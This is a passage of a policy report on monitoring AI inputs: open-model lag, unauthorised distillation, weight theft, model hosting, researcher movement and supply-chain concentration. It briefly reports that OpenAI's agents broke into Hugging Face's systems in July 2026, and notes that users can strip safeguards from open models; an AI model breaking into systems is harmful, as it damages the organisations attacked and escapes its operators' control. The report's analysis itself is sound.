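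How soon everyone gets such an input depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months between January and late May 2026, compared with three months in an earlier study that ran to October 2025. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model available and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resamples the test scores many times and counts the open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the samples. This test is lenient, and the average lag rises to six months if the open model's central score has to be higher.

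Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's capability scale. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. On central scores, K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release, and the lag grew daily until a better open model appeared. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap heavily, however, so the lenient test can give a shorter lag. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which also suggests that four months is too short. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about the same amount, and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart.

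Epoch acknowledges that its method may understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones. Developers of closed models also sometimes hold back their best systems. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference could come from outside companies running the open models badly during private tests.

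For cyberattack skills alone, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI gives the second result less weight because it used fewer networks than tasks. In 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

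The narrowing may not last. In October 2026, Epoch put the cyber lag at six to seven months, using its own tests and the newer GLM-5.3. The British and American institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had earlier judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open model on cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

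These results suggest that a government has roughly four to eight months to prepare between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same range for general abilities, based on other organisations' data. A government cannot reverse an open model's release. As AISI points out, users can remove the model's safeguards and run it on private machines that nobody monitors.

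### Distillation disputes

A developer who cannot download a model can still distil it by training a weaker model on its answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is over Chinese companies that distil American models without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models, but The Straits Times notes that distillation is not illegal. Current export controls do not cover it either, according to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

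In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. TechInformed reports that Anthropic identified Moonshot partly from data in the requests that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee the same month.

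Anthropic then told the Senate that Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. That averages about 1,150 exchanges per account, or fewer than 20 a day if the campaign lasted two months. An ordinary programmer could use Claude that much, so the accounts would stand out only as a group. By late November, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspect exchanges, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

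The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency supported the companies in September with a joint advisory that named six Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* describes how these developers allegedly bought access through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations" and spread requests across several cloud platforms. The agencies advised American developers to share information about suspect accounts and to alter answers slightly to make them less useful as training data. They also said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

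China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless. In a reply translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry said that American developers have themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models. This only partly supports its complaint of a double standard, because many Chinese models are open-weight and their licences often allow distillation, whereas the American complaint concerns fake accounts and broken terms of service.

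How far distillation accounts for Chinese progress is much less clear. The advisory calls it "the critical core" of these companies' development, according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. If the average exchange has 2,000 tokens, 200 million exchanges contain 400 billion tokens, less than 3% of what DeepSeek used for V3. But carefully chosen examples can matter far more than their volume suggests, as with the 10,750 used in Shanghai.

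American efforts to block distillation may show how much Chinese developers depend on it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which had helped them extract the model's reasoning. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, new Chinese models should now arrive later or improve less. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, originally expected in November, is late. However, the American rule on rented compute took effect the same month and may have contributed to the delay.

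Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that the two measures should affect different stages of training. Losing access to American models' answers would slow post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks, and so delay minor releases first. Losing rented compute would delay the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. A team could therefore compare delays in minor and major releases, but the comparison would be weak because there are so few companies. Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's design.

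Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July to put companies on the Entity List for covert, large-scale distillation. By mid-October the administration had listed nobody on those grounds, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities, whereas a student model learns only some of them. Google's threat analysts warned in September 2026 that hackers increasingly target AI companies' models and source code, WHDH reports. Leahy and Alfour complain that AI companies do not follow the security rules for military technology or require security clearances for employees. They add that unauthorised people gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos and that there are rumours of a leak to China. These rumours are weak evidence, and using a model through another person's account does not give someone its weights.

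Weights have leaked before. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody posted the files publicly. A government can assess how hard a theft would be, even though it cannot count thefts that nobody has noticed. If a developer limits the traffic leaving its storage system to one gigabyte an hour, a thief needs about 42 days to remove a terabyte over the network, which gives security staff time to notice. Inspectors could also check how many employees can read the weights and whether anyone can plug in an external drive.

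Requiring licences to export model weights would add a legal barrier but would not make copies easier to detect. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models, but it exempted open models.

### Hugging Face and other model hosts

Most people who want an open model get it from a hosting site, and Hugging Face is the best known. It has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, and more than 200,000 companies use it, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). It also hosts at least 500,000 datasets, as UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face* reports. A host is a service provider, like a cloud company, and makes no chips and generally no models. It can see who uploads a file, how large it is and how often people download it.

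Download counts do not measure how many copies of a model exist or how many people use them. A university may download a model once and share it with 300 students, while a company's software may download the same file every time it starts a new server. A hosting site can delete a model but cannot recover copies already downloaded, and the developer can move to another site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

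Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The price includes $11.9 billion for the company and about $1 billion in shares to keep its staff, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*. The Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

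Jensen Huang has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that users will not need Nvidia chips. Critics quoted by The Indian Express point out that Nvidia could keep both promises and still make models on the site run best on its own hardware. The purchase would give one company records of chip sales, chip locations and model downloads. This might simplify an assessment team's requests for information, but the team would depend even more on a supplier with a commercial interest in the answers.

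If British ministers listed models as a precursor resource, a host that made them available in Britain could fall under ControlAI's draft bill. The ministers would first have to decide how to measure a model, because the bill requires a quantity, capacity or throughput. They could use training compute, but that would make distilled models look much less capable than they are.

### Published research and the people who do it

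Research papers are easy to count, but a count gives them all equal weight. The paper that introduced the transformer was one of nearly 700 accepted in 2017 by NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. In 2025, the conference received more than 21,000 submissions and accepted about 5,300. Citations help identify important papers, though usually years later.

Leahy and Alfour want American companies to stop publishing key techniques. A published method reaches readers in every country on the same day, so a team learns almost nothing by tracing its movement. It may learn more by looking for work that has stopped appearing. If a company's leading researchers publish regularly on a problem and then all stop at about the same time, they may have found something valuable, or they may have changed jobs.

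Data on researchers is better but often old. The American think tank MacroPolo classified authors at the NeurIPS conference by where they took their first degree. Those with first degrees from China made up 47% of top-tier authors in 2022, up from 29% three years earlier, although more of the world's top-tier researchers worked in the United States than in China. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace later tracked 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. This does not support the idea of a mass return to China, but the study would miss researchers who now choose never to come to America.

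In 2025 the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, examined about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. A team that tracked only people moving between countries would have missed most of them.

Leahy and Alfour cite several departures from American companies, but some are less clear than they suggest. They describe Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started, as an Israeli company. It has offices in Tel Aviv and California, so its founding does not show that his expertise left the United States.

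Author lists also undercount people at the most secretive companies, who publish little. Suppose a team follows 1,000 researchers for three years, finds 60 in a new country and loses track of 150. The share who moved could be from 6% to 21%. The missing 150 may also be the most important to track, if they disappeared from author lists because a leading developer hired them. Visa and tax records would fill part of the gap, but each government holds only its own and has good reasons not to share them.

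### Which of these inputs to track

| Input | Best available method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Large open-weight models | Count | Public releases and hosting sites |
| Major labelling companies and model hosts | Count | Company records |
| Developers' spending on data | Count if they must report it, otherwise sample | Invoices and contracts |
| Lag of open models | Sample | Test scores |
| Contents of training data | Sample | Published descriptions and inspections |
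| Unauthorised distillation | Sample | Suspect accounts that developers have found |
| Movement of researchers | Sample | Author lists, visas and job records |
| Security of closed weights | Judge | Audits and interviews |
| Value of secret methods and expertise | Judge | Opinions of independent specialists |

The argument for tracking these inputs is that a register of chips alone would mislead. A developer with 10,000 chips, a strong open model, good practice environments and thirty people who have trained frontier systems before is far ahead of one that has the same chips but starts from nothing. Compute figures cannot show this difference, and a government would most want to know about the developer that is ahead.

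One argument against tracking data and models is that it would not work. People can copy a dataset faster than officials can record it, and those with the most to hide would be the least likely to report what they have. Another is that tracking would burden honest users. A hospital that adapts an open model to its own records can keep patients' data on its own machines, which AISI lists as a benefit, and AISI's own safety researchers need access to weights. If every download required a licence, the hospital might give up, while a determined developer could still get a copy from someone else.

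Tracking skilled people does more direct harm than tracking data or models. The US Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018 to find economic spies and ended it in 2022 after complaints that it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. A list of AI researchers sorted by nationality could have the same effect and drive away the people a government wants to keep. An assessment team could answer most of its questions about researchers' movements with anonymous totals.

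Supporters of open models also argue that defenders need them. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because hospitals cannot adapt within a week as criminal gangs can. They disagree about whether to release dangerous capabilities, but testing a model after its release need not restrict anyone.

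Tracking a small number of organisations is therefore easier to justify than tracking individuals. A team could test each leading open model when it is released, and ask the largest developers once a year what they spend on data and who supplies it. Perhaps a few dozen companies would receive these requests, and most of them already keep the records. For distillation, theft and secret methods, the team would need specialists to estimate a range and explain their reasons, and it should publish those estimates separately from anything it has counted.

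## Measuring how concentrated the suppliers are

How many companies an assessment team has to question depends on how concentrated each stage of the supply chain is. Economists usually measure this in two ways. The leading-firm share is the percentage of a market that the largest supplier holds. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes in every supplier:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²,

where each s is one supplier's share in per cent. Four suppliers with 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% give 3,600 + 625 + 100 + 25 = 4,350. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would have the same score, which in this example is about 2.3.

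The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission classify a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, under the merger guidelines they issued in 2023. Their previous guidelines, from 2010, set the threshold at 2,500. The example scores well above both. Officials chose these thresholds to judge whether a merger might harm competition, so a score above 1,800 doesn't mean that one supplier could stop the flow of an input.

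### Foundries, memory and cloud

For foundries, the latest shares come from the research firm TrendForce. TSMC took 72.5% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9%, SMIC with 5.4%, UMC with 3.9% and GlobalFoundries with 3.2%, according to UDN's *集邦：今年晶圓代工Q2營收逼近534.9億美元續創新高* (2026). The revenues of the next five imply 2.3% for Hua Hong and about 0.8% for each of the others. The index is therefore

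5,256 + 35 + 29 + 15 + 10 + 5 + 3 ≈ 5,350,

and TSMC alone accounts for 98% of it. Annual shares in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) give about 4,300 for 2024 and 5,000 for 2025, so the market is concentrating quickly.

The foundry market covers every chip that a foundry makes for another company, including simple ones for household appliances, but not the chips that companies such as Intel make for themselves. TSMC had about 90% of the narrower market for the most advanced chips in 2024, which gives a concentration index between 8,100 and 8,200. An assessment of AI inputs should use this narrower market, although its figures are older and less detailed.

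High-bandwidth memory is less concentrated. The second-quarter shares were 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron (101% in total because of rounding), which give an index of about 3,900. The index was about 4,250 a quarter earlier, before Samsung's share rose.

Cloud provision looks very different. Synergy Research Group defines its market as rented computing infrastructure, platforms for building software, and private clouds that a provider hosts for one customer. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of revenue, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* adds 4% each for Oracle and Alibaba, 3% for SpaceX, and 2% each for CoreWeave and Anthropic. Another twelve companies have about 1% each. Together they give

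676 + 361 + 256 + 16 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 4 + 12 ≈ 1,350.

Each of the remaining firms has a share of less than half a per cent, so together they add at most 6 points. Rounding in the published shares could move the result by about 60 points either way, but it would still be below 1,800.

The OECD nevertheless lists cloud among the concentrated stages, because three firms hold more than 60% of the market. Both results are correct. The index is fairly low because no firm has much more than a quarter of the market and dozens of small firms share the rest. The OECD also cautions that it did not formally define any of the markets it assessed. It names Siemens as the third large supplier of design software in one chapter and Arm in another.

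Definitions matter even more when comparing estimates from different research firms. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives the three leading providers 29%, 20% and 13% of the market for the third quarter of 2025, which together contribute 1,410 points. Computer Weekly's *Global cloud infrastructure spending hits $102.6bn in Q3 2025* reports Omdia's estimates for the same quarter as 32%, 22% and 11%, which contribute 1,629 points. Omdia's definition, reproduced in Advanced Television's *Research*, does not mention hosted private clouds. Gartner put Amazon's share at about 37% in 2025, according to ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high*. That share alone would contribute 1,369 points, and a second provider with 21% would push the market over the 1,800 line.

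Market shares calculated from company accounts can also be wrong. Google Cloud reported revenue of $30.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which is 18% of Synergy's $167.7 billion market, but Synergy gives Google 16%. The reported revenue includes sales of TPUs to other data-centre operators, which are not cloud services.

None of these cloud figures measures AI compute directly. AI services make up about a third of the market Synergy tracks, and the rest includes ordinary storage, databases and websites.

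### Firms, owners and countries

The same industry can look open or closed depending on what the team counts as one supplier.

| Unit | What the share measures | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Cloud revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon, 26% | About 1,350 |
| Country of the provider's headquarters | Same | United States, at least 77% | At least 6,000 |
| Country of the market | Same | United States, 44% | At least 1,900 |
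| Owner of the chips | AI compute, end of 2025 | Google, 25% | At least 1,150 |
| Developer using the chips | Working AI compute, December 2025 | OpenAI, 11% | At least 325 |
| Country where the chips are | AI compute sold since 2022 | United States, 72% | About 5,300 |

The second row adds up the shares of the American companies that Synergy names. The 44% in the third row comes from a later report on the same data by the Russian technology site ServerNews. The gap between the two rows is largely American providers' foreign business. The 77% is more relevant to a government that worries about American sanctions or court orders, because a US order can affect an American company's customers abroad as well as in the United States.

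Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives ownership shares only for Google and for the five largest companies combined (just over 70%). If Google has 25% and the other four split 46% evenly, the five contribute 25² + 4 × 11.5² ≈ 1,150 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Any uneven split among the four would raise the total.

The concentration index for developers depends almost entirely on whether their shares are calculated from the world's working AI compute or only from the compute the leading developers use. The five leading developers used about 38% of the world total, and their shares of that total contribute 325 points to the index. If the market is defined as these five alone, OpenAI's share rises to 28% and the index to about 2,200. Both figures are valid, but the first reflects how much of the world's compute a few laboratories control, while the second reflects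 how evenly matched they are.

National markets can be much more concentrated than the world market. Competition authorities in France, the Netherlands, Britain, Japan and South Korea studied their cloud markets in 2022 and 2023. Amazon's share in these studies ranged from 40% to 62%, according to the OECD. A 62% share alone adds 3,844 points to a country's concentration score, nearly three times the current world score.

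### What a market share leaves out

Suppose a supplier with 80% of a market stops selling. Its rivals have idle factories that could cover 30% of world demand, and they could build the rest of the missing capacity in six months. Customers lose half of the normal supply for six months, or three months' worth in total. In general,

months of supply lost = (share that stops − rivals' spare capacity) × months to replace it.

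SK Hynix has a smaller share of its market, 50%, but memory makers have almost no spare capacity. SK Hynix's packaging plant in Indiana will take about three years from groundbreaking to mass production. With no spare capacity and a three-year wait, customers would lose 18 months' worth of world supply if they lost SK Hynix, six times as much as if they lost the larger supplier in the example. The formula is crude because it ignores stockpiles and assumes that new capacity arrives all at once.

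The formula also treats all supply alike, regardless of how quickly its loss would be felt. If TSMC stopped production, AI chips already in data centres would keep running, and the shortage of new chips would grow month by month. Customers of a large cloud provider would lose their computing as soon as it went offline.

Several stages may also depend on the same company. If three chip designers each had a third of the AI chip market, the HHI would be 3,333. But if all three sent their designs to TSMC, having three designers would offer no protection against a disruption there. The real market is similar, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon compete in design but rely on the same foundry. Samsung, a milder case, is the second-largest foundry and the second-largest maker of high-bandwidth memory. Evertiq reports that Samsung's foundry makes the logic chips at the base of its own HBM4, so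 a strike at the foundry could also reduce memory output.

Neoclouds add variety among cloud providers but not further up the supply chain. ITPro reports that Synergy counts nine of them among the world's 40 largest cloud providers. Most run on Nvidia chips, so a customer that moves from Microsoft to CoreWeave still depends on Nvidia and TSMC.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Market shares treat companies as independent, and in this industry many of them own parts of one another. The OECD collected agreements from just six weeks in September and October 2025:

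| Companies | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI | Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installs its systems |
| AMD and OpenAI | OpenAI to use AMD chips, with an option on 10% of AMD's shares |
| Oracle and OpenAI | $300 billion of cloud computing over five years |
| Nvidia and CoreWeave | $6.3 billion order; Nvidia must buy capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell |
| Nvidia and Intel | Nvidia to invest $5 billion for about 4% of Intel |
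| ASML and Mistral | ASML to invest $1.5 billion for 11% of Mistral |

Money can travel in a circle under such agreements. Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, and Oracle buys chips from Nvidia. Some announced sums are upper limits or intentions, so a team should record what each party has paid separately from what it has promised.

Treating two linked firms as one gives an estimate of how much these ties could raise the HHI. If their shares are a and b, the index rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, and combining their cloud shares of 26% and 2% would add 2 × 26 × 2 = 104 points. American merger guidelines treat an increase of more than 100 points as significant in a highly concentrated market. But Amazon owns only a minority stake in Anthropic, and Google is also an investor, so 104 overstates the effect.

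The suppliers' revenues also overlap. Epoch AI lists Amazon and Google as Anthropic's main compute suppliers, so a revenue count includes both what Anthropic pays Amazon for chips and what customers pay Anthropic for models that run on those chips.

The HHI does not capture links between companies at different stages of the supply chain, because those companies don't compete in the same market. OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, which covers a December 2025 meeting, concludes that such links can make companies more efficient but can also let them shut rivals out. A guaranteed customer may persuade a data-centre company to build, as CoreWeave's agreement with Nvidia shows. In a shortage, though, a chipmaker that owns part of one customer has a reason to serve it first. A team that wants to know who would get scarce chips needs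 a list of shareholdings and supply contracts as well as market shares.

### Competition, political power and national dependence

The OECD does not regard concentration as a problem in itself. A company that spent decades developing a technology may have earned its lead, and the prospect of such a lead encourages others to invest. The risk is that the leader may later find it easier to block competitors than to keep improving.

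Whether suppliers are becoming more concentrated depends on the stage of the supply chain. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that the commercial AI industry seems likely to become less competitive. Corrigan fears a "digital monoculture" in which a few American developers build nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses. His main historical example is AT&T. Its telephone monopoly paid for Bell Labs, whose inventions led to semiconductors and solar cells, but the company also held back products that threatened its business, such as the answering machine. A 1956 antitrust settlement made AT&T license more than 7,800 patents without charge, and follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%.

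The example supports both sides, because the monopoly also paid for the research. Corrigan accepts this and cites evidence that innovation is highest with moderate competition. Companies have no reason to take risks when there is too little competition, and they can't afford to when there is too much.

Newer evidence on AI models is more encouraging than Corrigan's forecast. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period. The number of developers offering the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and none kept that position for more than a few months. A cheap, modest model can qualify for that group, so the eight are not necessarily all potential developers of ASI. The OECD also expects the risks to grow, mainly because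 chips and cloud services remain concentrated among a few suppliers. Corrigan may therefore be right about the inputs even if he was too pessimistic about models.

Vipra and Myers West (2023) focus more on politics in *Computational Power and AI*, a report from the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. They argue that control over compute determines who can build AI, what they build and who profits. They point out that even Microsoft had to ration its chips and listed a GPU shortage as a business risk, and that the largest academic model of recent years used only 1% as much compute as the largest industrial one. They also doubt that public funding for compute would change much if governments spent it on contracts with the same cloud companies.

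These facts are good evidence of economic dependence in 2023. Political power arising from that dependence is harder to measure, but Nvidia's successful campaign against chip restrictions in the 2025 defence bill is one example. The OECD warns that dominant companies could influence the rules that govern them. The practical danger for an assessment team is that the companies with the best data may also be lobbying over how officials use it.

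Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, is concerned about AI failures and attacks on AI systems. Its paper *The Invisible Backbone* notes that only a handful of companies build the models that other industries use, so a flaw in one model could affect everything built on it. ARI wants the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status for systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. The government would then choose a lead agency, decide which companies belong to the sector, and set up channels for sharing warnings. ARI defines the sector to include chip design and manufacturing, data centres, model developers and the services that deliver models to users.

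ARI applies a four-part test that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency proposed. The assets must serve a common function, their disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must fail to manage the risks, and coordination must help. AI probably passes the first and last parts. The evidence that disruption would be debilitating is weaker. ARI cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI several times a week or daily, but people can use a tool every day and still manage without it. Switching off an AI service for a day in a few agencies and recording which tasks stopped would be a better test of dependence.

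The designation could help an assessment, because a lead agency would need a map of the sector's companies and sites. It could also create a conflict, because officials who protect critical infrastructure try to keep it running, while a government trying to stop an attempt at ASI might have to shut part of it down. Officials would need to know in advance which hospitals, banks and ministries use the same servers.

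Countries with little compute face a different problem, because they have few domestic companies to regulate. Countries other than the United States and China share about 18% of the world's AI compute. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, with 5,400 chips, has roughly 0.03% of the AI compute that companies had sold by the end of 2025. The OECD estimates that AI investment in the United States in 2025 was more than twice that of all other OECD countries, so the gap is likely to widen.

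Such countries can still benefit from foreign AI. But according to the OECD, depending on it puts them at risk of higher prices, interruptions, export controls, conflicting regulations and loss of access to the best models. Hosting a data centre reduces only some of these risks, because a foreign owner may control the software, and a foreign government may control the supply of replacement chips.

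### Whether concentration makes control easy

Five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, so a government that wants to monitor it can start with good records from those five. Future production is even simpler to track, through ASML and TSMC. This is the best argument that concentration helps monitoring, and it is convincing for a first estimate of the total.

The argument from concentration is much less convincing for finding a hidden project. The 29% of the world's AI compute outside the five largest owners is about 5.8 million H100e. If each performed like the example chip from earlier sections, that would be enough for about 180 simultaneous ninety-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The HHI makes this easy to overlook because squaring the shares gives small ones almost no weight. A company with 1% of the world's AI compute adds a single point to the index, but its roughly 200,000 H100e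 could complete such a run in about two weeks.

A more useful measure for a monitor is how many companies it must register to cover a given share of the market. Synergy's cloud figures show how quickly the returns fall:

| Companies registered | Share of cloud revenue covered |
|---|---|
| Largest 3 | 61% |
| Largest 8 | 76% |
| Largest 20 | 88% |
| All | 100%, with at least 24 more companies |

The last row follows from the shares. If each remaining firm has less than 0.5%, it takes more than 24 of them to make up the missing 12%, and the true number is probably in the hundreds. Private clusters that nobody rents out would not appear in the table.

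Concentration also helps only governments that have authority over the suppliers. The Dutch government can license ASML's exports, and the US government can put pressure on the Dutch, but Malaysia can do neither. And a very large supplier may be too important to restrict. If a provider had 62% of a country's cloud market, suspending its licence would disrupt so many public services that ministers might never do it. Ordering the provider to drop one customer would be more realistic.

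Restrictions may also push buyers towards new suppliers and so reduce the concentration that made the restrictions possible. Among foundries other than TSMC, SMIC's share rose from 16% in 2024 to almost 20% in the second quarter of 2026. Its share of the whole foundry market doesn't show this gain because of TSMC's boom in AI chips. That share stayed between about 5% and 6% from early 2023 to the second quarter of 2026, while SMIC's quarterly revenue rose from $1.46 billion to $3 billion, UDN reports.

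Evertiq attributes part of SMIC's growth in late 2025 to China's effort to buy from domestic suppliers, which fits the idea that restrictions give those suppliers a protected market. But much of the latest increase has other causes. According to UDN, computer makers stocked up early and a memory shortage raised demand for flash chips. SMIC's total revenue is also a poor measure of how many AI processors it can make.

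There is clearer evidence of a change in the Chinese market for AI chips, where the 2025 estimate of 54% for Nvidia and 28% for Huawei implies an HHI of 3,700 to 4,000. Nvidia's share of over 80% of AI GPUs worldwide implies an HHI above 6,400, although that market excludes custom chips such as TPUs. Buyers in China had moved further from Nvidia than buyers elsewhere, but they had worse chips as a result. Restrictions can therefore create new suppliers whose products are worse than those of the restricted supplier, and a government that relies on a chokepoint should expect the chokepoint to lose value over years rather than months.

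Cloud customers can move much faster, even without restrictions. SpaceX began selling cloud services in 2026 and was among the ten largest providers by the third quarter, helped by data centres it already had. ControlAI's draft bill would have officials review their register of providers once a year, so a company could start selling cloud services and reach the world's top ten between reviews. Requiring providers to report when they pass a certain capacity would close most of that gap.

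Oversight could also strengthen the companies it targets, because many of its costs are fixed. Suppose customer checks and reports cost each provider $5 million a year. Amazon's cloud business would spend about 0.003% of its $184 billion annualised revenue. A neocloud with revenue of $100 million would spend 5%, which might be its entire profit. Customers might then prefer a large provider they trust to keep its licences.

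Some existing measures favour large American companies. The November 2026 rule largely exempts American companies from its licence requirement for five countries, and Nvidia requires only foreign neoclouds to use its tracking software. Both measures are too recent to show any effect on market shares. Neoclouds have been gaining on most established providers, so any burden from oversight has not yet outweighed the demand for chips. A team could test whether the rule affects market shares by comparing providers' shares in the five countries with those in similar markets before and after the rule.

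The ControlAI draft would reduce the problem by prioritizing providers with a significant national share, which puts most of the cost on those that can afford it. But this would weaken monitoring of smaller owners. If officials exempted every owner with less than 0.5% of the world's AI compute, an exempt company could still have nearly 100,000 H100e, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

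## Collecting the information and checking the assessment

Most of the facts an assessment team needs are already recorded somewhere. Exporters keep invoices, utilities keep meter readings and cloud companies keep customer accounts. But different laws govern access to different records, and they often allow access for only one purpose.

### What officials can already demand

| Source | United States | United Kingdom | What is missing |
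|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory company surveys | Defense Production Act, while Congress keeps it in force | Statistics of Trade Act 1947 | A regular British return on AI compute that officials may use for enforcement |
| Export licences and customs entries | Export Control Reform Act 2018 and customs law | Export Control Act 2002 and customs law | Customs codes that identify the chip model |
| Chipmakers' sales ledgers | Export records, plus surveys for domestic sales | Only records that British companies hold | British access to Nvidia's ledger |
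| Cloud customer records | Partly, through export rules | Only security information from larger providers | A general duty to identify and report large customers |
| Energy records | Federal surveys of large energy users, plus state permits | Planning files and grid-connection records | A duty to declare the chips that use the power |
| Intelligence | Existing agencies | Existing agencies | Usually staff and priorities rather than law |

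The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information about industries that matter to national defence, and the Commerce Department uses it for compulsory surveys. In 2023 Joe Biden issued an executive order under the act that required companies to report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished the detailed rules. So a president could probably create a register of large clusters without a new law, but a successor could abolish it just as quickly.

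American exporters must keep records of controlled sales for five years and show them to officials on request. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles trade statistics, can require companies to report large sales of services to foreigners, including cloud computing. It may use these reports only for statistics and analysis, so it could help a team estimate how much cloud computing foreigners rent in total but not investigate a particular customer.

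British law has similar limits. The Office for National Statistics can make a company answer a survey, but the law restricts what it may do with individual answers. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers ask about acquisitions in sensitive industries such as AI and computing hardware. This helps trace who has bought a company or its assets, but not who rents from it. Larger cloud companies must already register with the Information Commissioner, who can question them about security. None of these laws makes a provider regularly report how many chips each large customer uses, as ControlAI's draft bill would.

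A British team would depend on other governments for information about anything outside Britain, including the US government for Nvidia's exports, the Dutch government for ASML's and the Taiwanese government for TSMC's. They would have to agree on what to count before exchanging figures. Each GB200 contains two GPUs, for example, so the same stock could be recorded as 50,000 or 100,000 chips. Intelligence agencies can look for sites that no company reports, but they often can't reveal how they found them, so their figures are hard for anyone else to check.

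### Three American mandates

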